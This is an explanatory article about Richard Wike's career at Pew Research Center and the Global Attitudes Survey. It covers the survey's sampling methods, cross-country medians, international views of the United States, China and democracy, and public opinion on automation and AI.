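# Richard Wike and Pew Research Center's International Surveys

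## Wike's career and the survey he directs

Richard Wike is a political scientist who directs global attitudes research at Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington, DC. His team runs the Global Attitudes Survey, a repeated poll of adults in many countries. For most of its history the survey has covered foreign policy, democracy and the economy, and Wike has written mostly about those subjects. More recently, it has also covered artificial intelligence. In a post on the social network Bluesky on 15 October, Wike (2025) announced a report, based on the survey, on how people in 25 countries see AI.

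### From Emory to Pew

Wike has a doctorate in political science from Emory University in Atlanta. His first job in polling was as a senior research analyst at Schapiro Research Group, also in Atlanta, according to the Milken Institute's *Richard Wike*. He then became a senior associate at Greenberg Quinlan Rosner Research, where he provided research and strategic advice to companies and to political campaigns abroad. His current work differs from campaign polling because Pew does not take sides.

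Neither that biography nor Pew Research Center's own page on him gives dates for these jobs. His time at Pew is easier to trace because its reports print staff names and titles. The press contacts in *American Character Gets Mixed Reviews* (2005), released that June, include a senior project director, Carolyn Funk, but not Wike. A year later, *No Global Warming Alarm in the U.S., China* (2006) lists Wike with that title. He probably joined between those two reports, though a list of press contacts is not a full staff list. He was a senior researcher by October 2007, when Pew released *World Publics Welcome Global Trade* (2007), and an associate director by July 2009, when it released *Confidence in Obama Lifts U.S. Image Around the World* (2009).

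Wike became director in the autumn of 2013. *Muslim Publics Share Concerns about Extremist Groups* (2013), dated 10 September, still lists him as associate director. The cover of Pew Research Center's *Despite Challenges, Africans Are Optimistic about the Future* (2013), dated 8 November, gives his title as director of global attitudes research, though the staff list inside still has the old title. Andrew Kohut had run the project until then. He had also been Pew's president, but he handed that post to the journalist Alan Murray, whose appointment Pew Research Center (2012) announced in November 2012, and stayed on as founding director. According to MrWeb, a news site for the market research trade, Kohut was to direct the Global Attitudes Project, as it was then called, during 2013.

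In an early paper, *Where Terrorism Finds Support in the Muslim World*, Wike and his Pew colleague Nilanthi Samaranayake used Pew's 2005 data from six predominantly Muslim countries to study what was associated with support for terrorism. They compared whether people thought violence against civilians in defence of Islam was ever justified, whether they thought suicide attacks on Westerners in Iraq were justifiable, and how much confidence they had in Osama bin Laden. The three measures did not follow the same pattern. In Morocco, 79% said violence against civilians was never justified, up from 38% a year earlier, yet it was the only one of the six countries where a majority called attacks on Westerners in Iraq justifiable. Wike and Samaranayake presented a longer version of the paper at a conference of American pollsters in Montreal in May 2006.

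Wike and Samaranayake then ran regressions, which estimate how strongly each factor is associated with an attitude when the other factors are held fixed. Age and education hardly mattered. Women were less supportive than men on two of the three measures, and richer people thought worse of bin Laden. People with hostile views of the United States were more supportive of terrorism, and support also varied by country, even after controlling for the other factors. Wike and Samaranayake conclude that views of America "drive" such support, but one round of interviews can't establish this, since the influence could run the other way or a third factor could explain both. The finding about countries is better supported, and it is a good reason to poll many of them separately.

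### The Global Attitudes Survey

The project began in June 2001, when The Pew Charitable Trusts, still Pew's main funder, committed $3.8 million to it, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Pew Global Attitudes Project*. The plan was an international survey on globalisation and democratisation. The attacks of 11 September came before interviewing began, and Kohut added questions on the war on terrorism and America's standing abroad. The first survey of the general public followed in the summer of 2002, with 38,263 interviews in 44 countries.

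Pew ran six more rounds up to the spring of 2006, all smaller, ranging from six countries to 21 publics. The last of them included 16,710 interviews in 15 countries. By 2013, Pew had conducted more than 330,000 interviews in 60 countries. The countries change from round to round, so results can be compared over time only in places where Pew has asked the same question more than once.

Pew designs the survey and hires other firms to handle the interviewing. Princeton Survey Research Associates International directed the fieldwork in 2013. Gallup, Langer Research Associates and the Social Research Centre directed it for the spring 2025 round, which included the AI questions, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. That round used telephone, face-to-face and online interviews.

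The usual reason for mixing survey methods is to reach more of the population. A sample can represent a country only if nearly every adult has some chance of being selected, and telephone and online polls miss people who lack a phone or internet access. Where almost everyone has a phone, calling is quick and far cheaper than travelling, but where coverage is patchy, interviewers have to go door to door. In the 2013 round, they worked in person in all eight African countries, and in South Africa they used five languages. Mixing methods can make results harder to compare, because people do not always give an interviewer the same answer they would give online. The same problem affects comparisons over time in Pew's American results, since Pew moved from telephone polls to an online panel. In his slides for a talk, *American Public Opinion on Foreign Policy*, Wike (2026) labels the telephone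 years and the panel years separately on his charts of long-term trends.

A national sample is a group of respondents whose answers can represent a country's adult population. In Kenya in 2013, a typical case, the survey team first divided the country by province and settlement size so that villages and cities would each have their proper share of the sample. In this kind of design, the team then randomly selects small areas within each group, households within those areas, and one adult in each household. The Kenya survey included 798 interviews and had a margin of sampling error of 4.3 percentage points. If 50% of the sample gave a particular answer, the share among all Kenyan adults would very probably be between about 46% and 54%.

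The size of that margin depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on how many live in the country. Nigeria has more than ten times Tunisia's population, but each had a sample of about 1,000 and a margin of 4.0 points. The way of drawing the sample matters too. For a simple random sample of *n* people the margin, at its widest, is

1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*),

which for 798 people gives 3.5 points. Kenya's margin was wider mainly because neighbours tend to resemble one another, so ten interviews in one village tell a pollster less than ten interviews in ten villages. Working backwards from 4.3 points, the 798 clustered interviews were worth roughly 520 independent ones. Pollsters accept the loss because sending interviewers to 798 scattered addresses would cost too much.

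Some people have no chance of being selected. The 2013 Nigerian sample left out the states of Borno and Yobe and parts of Taraba, about 5% of the population, and the Egyptian sample left out the frontier governorates, about 2%. The margin of error does not account for such gaps or, as Pew notes in its methodology, for badly worded questions.

In the United States, Pew uses its American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly selected adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Pew now recruits from the Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It writes to a random sample of households and asks for the adult with the next birthday. In the wave of 24 to 30 March 2025, Pew sampled 4,045 panel members and 3,605 took part, 145 of them by telephone and the rest online. That is a response rate of 89% among the panel members sampled. Pew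 puts the cumulative rate at 3%, after accounting for everyone who ignored the original invitation or later dropped out. It then weights the answers, giving more influence to people from underrepresented groups, until the sample matches the adult population on a set of known characteristics. Even after weighting, the people who joined the panel may think differently from those who did not.

### How a cross-country median works

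Pew normally summarizes a survey of two dozen countries with the cross-country median, the middle value when the countries' percentages are listed in order. Suppose the shares of adults who answer yes to a question are as follows (the figures are invented).

| Country | Answering yes |
|---|---|
| India | 20% |
| Kenya | 38% |
| Sweden | 45% |
| Israel | 52% |
| Greece | 61% |

The median is 45%, Sweden's figure, with two countries below it and two above. India counts as much as Greece, although well over nine-tenths of the people in these five countries live in India. Weighting each country by its population would give about 21%. If India's figure doubled to 40%, hundreds of millions more people would be saying yes, but the median would still be 45%. The median is therefore the middle country's figure, not the share of all people in these countries who said yes.

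With an even number of countries, the median is halfway between the middle two, so it can be far from the result in every country. In 2013 Pew reported that a median of 52% in eight Asian and Pacific countries called their economy good. The middle two were Australia, at 67%, and Indonesia, at 37%, so no country was near 52%. Four publics were clearly content with their economy and four clearly were not, as Pew noted in the text beside the figure. There is a good argument for using medians, because the survey covers only a selection of countries and a population-weighted average would mostly reflect Indian opinion in years when India took part, then change sharply when it did not. But anyone who quotes a median should also look at how much the countries differ.

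### Speaking for the data

According to Wike's slides, Pew does "not take policy positions or make recommendations". When he speaks for Pew, he can report what people think and suggest why they think it, but he cannot tell a government what to do about it. Kohut (2007), in *Testimony of Andrew Kohut*, followed the same rule before a House subcommittee, offering information about America's image problem but declining to recommend a solution. He had also spoken at an earlier Senate hearing (Kohut, 2006, *Remarks of Andrew Kohut to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing*). Wike himself appears not to have testified before Congress.

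Wike has written for *The Atlantic*, *Foreign Affairs* and the *Journal of Democracy*, among other publications. He spoke at the Council of Europe's World Forum for Democracy in 2016 and sat on a Milken Institute panel about the 2024 American elections.

In interviews he tends to qualify headline numbers. When Pew's 47-country survey of 2007 found that support for suicide bombing had fallen in much of the Muslim world, he told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that Palestinians were the exception: 70% said such attacks were often or sometimes justified, by far the highest share among the Muslim publics in the study, and the result was similar in every age group. In 2014 Pew found that half of the Chinese public had a favourable view of the United States, up from 43% two years before. Wike and his colleague Bruce Stokes suggested that a visit by Michelle Obama just before the interviews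 might have raised the figure temporarily, according to *China Business Review*'s *Pew Annual Survey finds 35 percent of Americans have a 'favorable' attitude*. One poll could not test this guess, but it is a useful warning against inferring a trend from two points.

In his June 2026 talk on American opinion of foreign policy, he went further in explaining people's views. He began with a March survey of 3,507 Americans, in which 70% of Republicans and people who lean Republican said that the United States considers other countries' interests when it makes policy, compared with 24% on the Democratic side. He then turned to focus groups with young adults, which can reveal people's reasons but not how common they are. He sorted the participants by whether they were on the left or right and whether they were outward-looking or domestically focused. Both domestically focused groups are wary of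 involvement abroad, but for different reasons. Those on the right think their country is in too much economic distress to send resources overseas. Those on the left feel a moral obligation to help other countries, but they distrust the way governments use power and want dramatic change at home before their country tells others what to do. A poll question that asked only whether the country should do less abroad would not distinguish between these two groups.

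## Surveys on the United States, China and democracy

Pew has asked people abroad two questions about America since the early years of the Global Attitudes Survey. The first is whether their opinion of the United States is very favourable, somewhat favourable, somewhat unfavourable or very unfavourable. Favourability is the share who give either favourable answer. The second is whether they have confidence in the American president to do the right thing in world affairs. Both are trend questions, meaning that Pew repeats them in the same words so that a change in the answers can't be due to the wording. The answers don't show why people changed their minds.

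### Views of America under four presidents

The table shows the percentage of adults with a favourable view of the United States in four countries with long-running survey data. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026).

| Year | President | France | Germany | UK | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bush | 63 | 61 | 75 | 53 |
| 2008 | Bush | 42 | 31 | 53 | 70 |
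| 2009 | Obama | 74 | 64 | 69 | 78 |
| 2015 | Obama | 73 | 51 | 65 | 84 |
| 2017 | Trump | 46 | 35 | 50 | 74 |
| 2020 (summer) | Trump | 31 | 26 | 41 | 59 |
| 2021 | Biden | 65 | 59 | 64 | 76 |
| 2024 | Biden | 46 | 49 | 54 | 77 |
| 2025 | Trump | 36 | 33 | 50 | 61 |
| 2026 | Trump | 27 | 27 | 41 | 45 |

Favourable views of the United States fell sharply in Europe around the start of the Iraq war. In France they fell from 63% in the summer of 2002 to 31% in March 2003, and in Germany from 61% to 25%. They recovered a little by May but were low again when Bush left office.

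Ratings of the United States rose 32 points in France and 33 in Germany during Obama's first year. In Turkey they rose only from 12% to 15%, so a change of president was not always enough to improve America's image. Nor was a new president always necessary, since most of South Korea's gain came under Bush, from 46% in May 2003 to 70% in 2008.

The European gains disappeared in Trump's first term and returned under Biden, but they began to fade again well before Trump's second term. Favourable views of the United States in France fell by 19 points between 2021 and 2024 and by another 19 in the next two years. The 2026 figures for France and South Korea are the lowest in each country's series, though South Korea's is only one point below its previous low.

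Confidence in the U.S. president has swung more widely. In Germany, 11% had confidence in Trump in 2017, 67% in Biden in 2023, and 18% in Trump in 2025, according to *International views of the U.S. and its president are increasingly correlated* (Schulman, 2026). *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) compares Trump's ratings in France, Germany, Spain and the UK with Obama's and Bush's. Obama's ratings there were consistently much higher than Trump's. Trump's latest ratings are about equal to Bush's at the end of his second term, or somewhat higher.

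Changing the interview method can affect survey results. In 2024 Pew ran two polls in both Poland and Hungary, one by telephone and one face to face. In Poland, 77% of the telephone sample had a favourable view of the United States, compared with 86% of the face-to-face sample. In Hungary, the telephone figure was higher, at 62% compared with 52%. Pew now uses the telephone in both countries, so Polish figures from 2017 and 2026 are not strictly comparable.

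### The 2026 results

The June 2026 report, with Wike as first author, draws on 42,151 interviews conducted in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May. A median of 37% had a favourable view of the United States, 57% had an unfavourable one, and 23% had confidence in Trump. Among the 24 countries that Pew also polled in 2025, favourability fell in 15 and rose only in Mexico, from 29% to 40%. Confidence in Trump fell in 16 and rose in none.

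Individual countries differed widely from the medians. The seven where a majority had a favourable view were Israel (81%), Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Colombia, Hungary and the Philippines. In the West Bank and East Jerusalem, 9% did. Opinion also varied widely within some countries. In Nigeria, 63% had a favourable view overall. According to the web edition of Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, favourability among Nigerian Muslims fell from 73% to 36% in a year, while 82% of Nigerian Christians still had a favourable view.

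Opinion has also worsened on more specific questions. In Canada, 83% called the United States a reliable partner in 2022, and 35% did in 2026. Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026) reported medians of 47% reliable and 50% unreliable across all 36 countries. In 2023, 60% of Germans thought Washington considered the interests of countries like theirs. That share is now 23%, lower than any Pew measured in Germany between 2002 and 2007. A median of 39% said the American government respects its own people's freedoms, and the share saying so had dropped by at least ten points since 2021 in 12 of the 13 countries with earlier data. In 2014, with Obama still in office, this share also fell in some countries after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance.

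In an interview that NHPR (2025), a public radio station in New Hampshire, carried the year before, Wike said the ratings were low because people abroad want the United States to work with other countries on big problems and think worse of it when it acts alone. This fits the answers about other countries' interests, but it is an interpretation of many surveys, and no single question tests it.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, three weeks after interviewing began for that year's survey. Wike and colleagues used regression to check whether answers changed as the war went on, and found that views of the United States became more negative in some countries. This is stronger evidence of the war's effect than a comparison of two annual surveys, because fewer other things change in a few weeks than in a year. It isn't conclusive, since the people interviewers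 reach late can differ from those they reach early.

*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026), the July report, which Wike did not co-author, found that more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States in 25 of the 36 countries. The United States led in six (Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland), and the two were about level in the other five. Laura Silver, an associate director on Wike's team, told the Associated Press that China had never led before in roughly 20 years of Pew's polling, according to NPR's *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026).

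The change took three years. These are the medians for the 20 countries that Pew has polled every year since 2023:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of the United States | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| Favourable view of China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Confidence in the American president | 54% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Confidence in Xi Jinping | 19% | 19% | 25% | 31% |

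The United States went from 26 points ahead of China to 10 points behind. Of that 36-point swing, 22 points come from worse views of the United States and 14 from better views of China. In the companion report on China, Pew Research Center (2026) also attributes the reversal especially to America's decline. China's gain is partly a recovery from early in the pandemic, when views of it were near historic lows in many countries.

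China can be viewed more favourably than the United States and still be unpopular. In Germany, 33% had a favourable view of China and 27% of the United States, and in Sweden the figures were 27% and 19%. More people still say the US government respects its citizens' freedoms than say the same of China's, by medians of 39% to 26%. China does better on foreign policy in the 17 middle-income countries where Pew asked about it. A median of 75% there said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45% for China, and 69% called China a reliable partner, compared with 49% for the United States.

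A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations (2026), an American think tank, links the reversal to American tariffs, aid cuts and use of force. Trump's tariffs are unpopular, with a median of 18% approving of how he handles them. But people can dislike a policy without thinking less of the country because of it, and the favourability question does not measure their reasons.

### Does the president drive the country's image?

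In August, Schulman, writing alone, measured how closely people's views of the country follow their views of its president. He used the Pearson correlation, which is

*r* = cov(*x*, *y*) / (SD of *x* × SD of *y*),

where *x* is a person's rating of the United States and *y* is the same person's confidence in its president. The covariance on top is large and positive when people who give one a high rating tend to give the other a high rating too. Dividing by the two standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers are, keeps *r* between −1 and 1. At 0 there is no straight-line relationship, and at 1 a person's answer to one question would predict the other exactly.

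The median correlation across 23 countries was 0.31 in 2017 and 0.34 in 2024, then rose to 0.54 in 2025 and 0.55 in 2026. The share of the variation in one answer that the other can account for statistically, which is the square of *r*, grew from about 12% in 2024 to about 30% in 2026. In Canada, the correlation rose from −0.10 in 2024, under Biden, to 0.67 a year later. The link had also been fairly close in France, Germany, Spain and the UK in 2003, when *r* was between 0.48 and 0.60, but it was mostly weaker after that until 2025.

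Schulman uses South Korea and Poland as examples of the change. Among South Koreans without confidence in Trump, 71% had a favourable view of the United States in 2017, but 68% had an unfavourable view in 2026. In Poland, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.66, though this is weaker evidence because Pew switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews in between.

When Schulman compared countries instead of individuals, the correlation was much higher, at 0.90 in 2026. Averaging a thousand answers removes much of the randomness in individual answers, so national figures correlate more strongly than individual opinions do. There are still exceptions, such as Mexico, where 40% had a favourable view of the United States and 11% had confidence in Trump.

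Trump may be hurting America's image, but this can't be concluded from the correlation, which has the same limits as Wike's early regressions on terrorism. People who dislike the country may distrust whoever leads it, or anger about a war may shape both opinions. Schulman found that the median correlation also rose between 2017 and 2026 for Xi and China, from 0.35 to 0.51, and for Vladimir Putin and Russia, from 0.46 to 0.62. Neither country changed leader in that time, so part of the American trend may reflect a general change in how people judge countries.

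Schulman's figures also show that confidence in the president can't by itself explain the country's rating. Slightly more South Koreans had confidence in Trump in 2026 (22%) than in 2017 (16%), yet favourable views of the United States fell from 74% to 45%. In Sweden, confidence was almost the same in both years, at 10% and 11%, but favourable views fell from 45% to 19%. Perhaps people now blame the country for its president more than they once did, or his policies or Americans' decision to elect him twice may have changed their view of the country directly.

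The best evidence that presidents affect opinion of the United States comes from Pew's long-running series. Opinion shifted abruptly in several countries at once in 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, each time just after a new president took office. But new presidents also bring new policies, and these surveys can't separate the two effects. Pew could get better evidence from an experiment, for example by asking a random half of a sample about the president first and comparing their answers about the country with the other half's.

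### What people want from democracy

Wike has argued at greater length about democracy in two essays for the *Journal of Democracy*. The first, *Liberal Democracy’s Crisis of Confidence* (Wike and Fetterolf, 2018), uses a 2017 survey in which Pew asked people in 38 countries to rate five ways of governing. A median of 78% said representative democracy, in which elected representatives make the laws, was a good system. Direct democracy, in which citizens vote on major issues themselves, got 66%. Rule by experts instead of elected officials got 49%, rule by a strong leader whom parliament and the courts cannot block got 26%, and military rule got 24%.

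Wike and Fetterolf conclude that support for representative democracy is broad but not very deep. Only 33% called representative democracy a *very* good system, and in 34 of the 38 countries, at least half the public approved of one or more of the three undemocratic systems. The same pattern appears in a 2015 survey on rights, in which more than 80% thought it important to live in a country with free speech but only 56% thought it very important. Wike and Fetterolf argue that democracies also depend on unwritten rules, and that a public with a weak commitment to democracy may tolerate a leader who breaks them.

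The essay also looks at which groups are less committed to democracy. In the United States, 24% of people with a secondary education or less thought military rule would be good, compared with 7% of those with more education. In 19 countries, people who thought the economy was in bad shape were less likely to support representative democracy. These comparisons relate only two variables at a time, without the controls Wike used in his 2005 study of support for terrorism. Income and education tend to go together, so the essay cannot show which of them matters, or whether either does.

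The figure of 34 countries out of 38 depends heavily on expert rule, by far the most popular of the undemocratic systems. Someone who likes experts making decisions may be thinking of an independent central bank rather than of abolishing elections. Some people may also approve of whatever an interviewer describes. In India 34% said all five systems were good, though they are unlikely to have wanted all five at once.

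The second essay, *Why the World Is Down on Democracy* (Wike, 2025), puts more weight on frustration with politicians. Wike argues that people still want representative democracy but think representation is broken because parties and leaders do not respond to them. People also want different kinds of leaders, more power for ordinary citizens and new places for public debate. He made part of this case in a 2016 article with a title about voters who were "fed up with politicians" but had not given up on democracy.

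Pew's surveys give the argument a good deal of support. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports that across 24 countries, a median of 59% were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working and 74% thought elected officials did not care what people like them think. In 2025, majorities in 20 of 25 countries wanted major changes to their political system or complete reform. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *As the U.S. Nears Its 250th Birthday, Dissatisfaction With Democracy Is Widespread*, Wike notes that in seven of those countries, all rich, roughly half or more wanted significant change but lacked confidence that the system could change.

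### Is support for democracy falling?

Wike and Fetterolf were writing during a dispute about public support for democracy. Roberto Stefan Foa and Yascha Mounk had used the World Values Survey, another long-running international poll, to argue that this support was declining in established democracies and that young people in several Western countries thought democracy less essential than their elders did. Erik Voeten, a political scientist at Georgetown University, objected that their best-known chart counted only people who gave democracy the top score of ten, grouping those who chose nine with those who rejected democracy.

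Wike and Fetterolf's results support neither side completely. They found few consistent differences by age, and where there were differences, the young were often more likely to approve of the system in question, whether or not it was democratic. But their point about depth of commitment is also an answer to Voeten. If weak commitment lets leaders break the rules, a drop from the strongest answer to a milder one is worth measuring. Their essay cannot show a decline, because its main data come from one year.

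In Pew's surveys of 12 rich democracies, satisfaction with democracy fell between 2017 and 2019, recovered to a median of 49% in 2021, and then fell again. *Dissatisfaction with democracy remains widespread in many nations*, also from Pew, gives a later figure of 35% for 12 high-income countries. Well before this series, *Trouble in the Advanced Democracies?*, published in the same journal in 2000, described falling public confidence in nearly all the advanced democracies. Satisfaction is different from support, since people can be unhappy with a government because they care about democracy.

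Other scholars doubt that people mean the same thing by "democracy". Helen Kirsch and Christian Welzel have argued that in many countries people who say they support democracy understand it in authoritarian terms, for instance as obedience to rulers. Pew's 2017 questions partly avoid this problem because they describe each system instead of only naming it. But they describe only how laws are made, not the rights that liberal democracy also protects. People disagree a great deal about those rights. In the 2015 survey, a median of 80% would allow criticism of the government's policies, but only 35% would allow statements that offend minorities or religious people.

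The UnPopulist's *Americans May Be Turning Against Representative Democracy* gives a more pessimistic reading of Pew's American results, noting that the United States ranked 20th of 24 countries in support for representative democracy. As the article acknowledges, Pew surveyed Americans through an online panel but interviewed people in nearly every other country by telephone or face to face, so the difference in method may explain some of the gap.

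The most direct evidence for Wike's reading comes from a 2023 survey in which Pew asked people in 24 countries to say, in their own words, what would improve the way democracy works in their country. In many countries people asked for better politicians, and Americans mentioned reforming the government just as often. These answers suggest that people want to repair democracy rather than replace it, although a question about how to improve democracy left little room for anyone who would rather do without it.

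## Surveys on automation and AI

Wike's first work on this subject was a Pew report on job automation, published with Bruce Stokes in September 2018. It covered ten advanced and emerging economies, including Argentina, Greece, Japan, South Africa and the United States. Large majorities in every country thought that within 50 years robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of the work humans were doing at the time. Many people also expected that jobs would become harder to find and inequality would grow. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because a question about robots over 50 years can't be compared directly with later questions about AI over 20 years.

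Two years later, another Pew team asked about AI itself in an international survey on science. Johnson and Tyson (2020), in *Here's how opinions on the impact of artificial intelligence differ*, reported that views were generally more positive in the Asian publics surveyed than elsewhere. Men, younger adults and people with more education were often more likely to think AI was good for society. Wike's team found similar differences when it asked about AI five years later.

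### The 2025 survey of 25 countries

Three members of Wike's team, Jacob Poushter, Moira Fagan and Manolo Corichi, wrote the report he announced on Bluesky in October 2025. They used interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries, conducted between 8 January and 26 April, along with two American surveys. In March, Pew asked Americans about their trust in governments to regulate AI, and in June it asked a separate sample of 5,023 about their awareness of AI and concern about it. Pew therefore can't tell whether the Americans who worry most about AI are also the ones who distrust their government to regulate it.

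A median of 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% had heard a little and 14% had heard nothing. The share who had heard a lot ranged from 53% in Japan to 12% in Kenya. It tended to be higher in richer countries, and Pew Research Center reported a correlation of 0.81 between this share and a country's economic output per person. South Korea is an exception, a rich country where only 21% had heard a lot. In India and Kenya, fewer than half of adults had heard even a little, which means many respondents there either gave opinions on something new to them or gave none.

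Pew asked people how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The table shows six countries with very different results. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the three answers.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | None of these |
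|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

India and South Korea have similar figures in the first column for different reasons. Nearly all South Koreans answered, and most had mixed feelings. In India, about a quarter chose none of the three answers, and roughly 26% of those who chose one were mainly concerned. Israel had the largest share of mainly excited people of any country in the survey, but that share was below three in ten.

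Younger adults were much more likely than older ones to have heard a lot about AI. In Greece, 68% of adults under 35 had, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. In Japan the figures were 77% and 39%. Young people also tended to be more enthusiastic. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were more excited than concerned, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. In 18 of the 25 countries, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned.

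Men were more likely than women to have heard a lot about AI in more than half of the countries, with an especially wide gap in Hungary (49% to 27%). In many countries, women were more likely to be mainly concerned about it. People with less education were generally less aware of AI and more concerned about it. Awareness also varied with internet use. In Poland, 68% of people who were online almost constantly had heard a lot about AI, compared with 26% of everyone else. The effects of these characteristics are hard to separate because they overlap. Young adults, for example, tend to spend more time online.

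The survey also asked whether people trusted four authorities to regulate AI effectively. These are the medians across the 25 countries:

| | A lot of or some trust | Not too much or no trust |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust in people's own country to regulate AI varied the most, from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Among Americans, 44% trusted their country and 47% did not. Trust was higher among Republicans and people who lean Republican (54%) than among Democrats and people who lean Democratic (36%). The survey took place two months after Trump returned to office, so these answers may partly reflect views of the new administration. In many other countries, answers also varied with people's party or their support for the government. People who were enthusiastic about AI were generally more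 likely to trust their country to regulate it.

People outside the European Union trusted it to regulate AI almost as much as its own citizens did, with a median of 48% in the non-member countries and 54% in the nine member countries surveyed. Among the members, trust was highest in Germany and the Netherlands and lowest in France, Greece, Italy and Poland. Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe were less likely than other Europeans to trust the EU on AI and more likely to trust the United States.

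Pew Research Center noted that people's trust in each foreign regulator was closely related to their general opinion of it. In Indonesia and South Africa, where people had a better opinion of China than of the United States, they were also more likely to trust China to regulate AI. In 19 countries, younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust China to do this. Few people are likely to know much about Chinese or European AI law, so their general opinion of China or the EU probably strongly influences their answers.

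### The 2026 survey of 37 countries

Wike co-wrote the next study, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), with Laura Silver, Moira Fagan and Jordan Lippert. Pew published it on 17 September. The survey covered more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

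The main new question was whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In the American version, people could also answer that it would not make much difference or that they were not sure. In nearly every country, more people expected job losses than gains. The share expecting losses was highest in Australia and South Korea, at 76% each, according to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary of the results by the Russian news agency АПН. The United States came third at 71%, as TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) also reported.

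The table compares the 2026 answers on jobs and inequality with earlier results from the same five countries. It shows the share of people who expect fewer jobs, the share who expect a wider gap between rich and poor, and two figures from the 2025 survey.

| Country | Fewer jobs (2026) | Wider gap (2026) | Mainly concerned (2025) | Heard a lot (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 76% | 52% | 49% | 44% |
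| South Korea | 76% | 54% | 16% | 21% |
| United States | 71% | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Greece | 68% | 42% | 47% | 34% |
| Canada | 61% | 41% | 45% | 41% |

South Koreans were as likely as Australians to expect job losses but far less likely to be mainly concerned about AI. In 2026, South Korea was still among the few countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. People can evidently expect AI to eliminate jobs without being worried about it overall, perhaps because they think the benefits will make up for the losses or that their own job is safe.

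Southern (2026) reported in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones. (Pew uses the World Bank's classes, which group countries by national income per person.) But the lower figures in middle-income countries do not necessarily mean that people there are optimistic. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to add jobs than to cut them, and the difference, 27% to 26%, was within sampling error. The other 47% expected little difference, were not sure or did not respond. A group like this can lower the share expecting job losses without raising the share expecting new jobs.

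Fagan told Euronews Next that awareness helps explain the gap between richer and poorer countries. People in wealthier countries are more likely to have heard a lot about AI, and those who have heard more are more likely to expect it to eliminate jobs. Awareness is a plausible explanation, but it can't be the whole one. South Korea had unusually low awareness for a rich country in 2025, yet in 2026 it shared the highest expectation of job losses. Japan and Germany, where awareness is high, are not among the seven countries that АПН lists as the most pessimistic about jobs. People in rich and poor countries also do different kinds of work, and an office worker may find it easier to imagine AI doing their job than someone on a small farm.

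In every country, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. In most countries, no more than 10% expected a narrower gap. The share was highest in Pakistan, at 24%. Concern about inequality was also more common in richer countries, but fewer people expected a wider gap than expected job losses. In each of the five countries in the table, the share expecting fewer jobs was at least 20 points higher than the share expecting a wider gap, so at least a fifth of adults in each expected job losses but not more inequality.

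### Growing awareness and concern

Awareness of AI grew between the two surveys. The share who had heard a lot about it rose from 38% to 49% in Hungary, from 41% to 47% in Canada, and from 41% to more than half in Britain. In the United States it hardly changed, going from 47% to 48%. Americans were among the most aware in 2025, but by 2026 people in at least nine other countries were more likely to have heard a lot about AI.

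Changes in concern were smaller. The median share of people who were more concerned than excited was 34% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, while the median share who felt both equally was 42% and then 41%. Those medians come from different sets of countries, so comparing the same country in both years is better. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 45% to 50% in Canada, from 49% to 53% in Australia, from 48% to 52% in Brazil and from 50% to 52% in the United States.

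Sampling error could account for some of these changes. For two independent random samples of 1,000 people each, the margin of error on the difference between them is at its widest

1.96 × √(0.25 / 1000 + 0.25 / 1000),

or about 4.4 percentage points. It is larger for clustered samples, such as Brazil's. With samples of that size, only Canada's increase would be clearly outside the margin, and not by much. The American samples were larger, but a two-point change is too small to mean much there either. Four increases in four countries are more persuasive than any one of them would be alone, though these four were also the countries with the most concern in 2026, so they may not be typical.

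The increase came mainly from young adults. Older people were still more likely to be concerned in 2026, but young adults were catching up, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. This is a change from 2025, when young people stood out mostly for knowing more about AI and being more enthusiastic about it.

In several countries at very different income levels, including Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden, Indonesia, India and Malaysia, adults aged 18 to 34 were more likely than older people to expect job losses. Young adults have more of their working lives ahead of them, so a question about the next 20 years concerns them more directly than it does people close to retirement.

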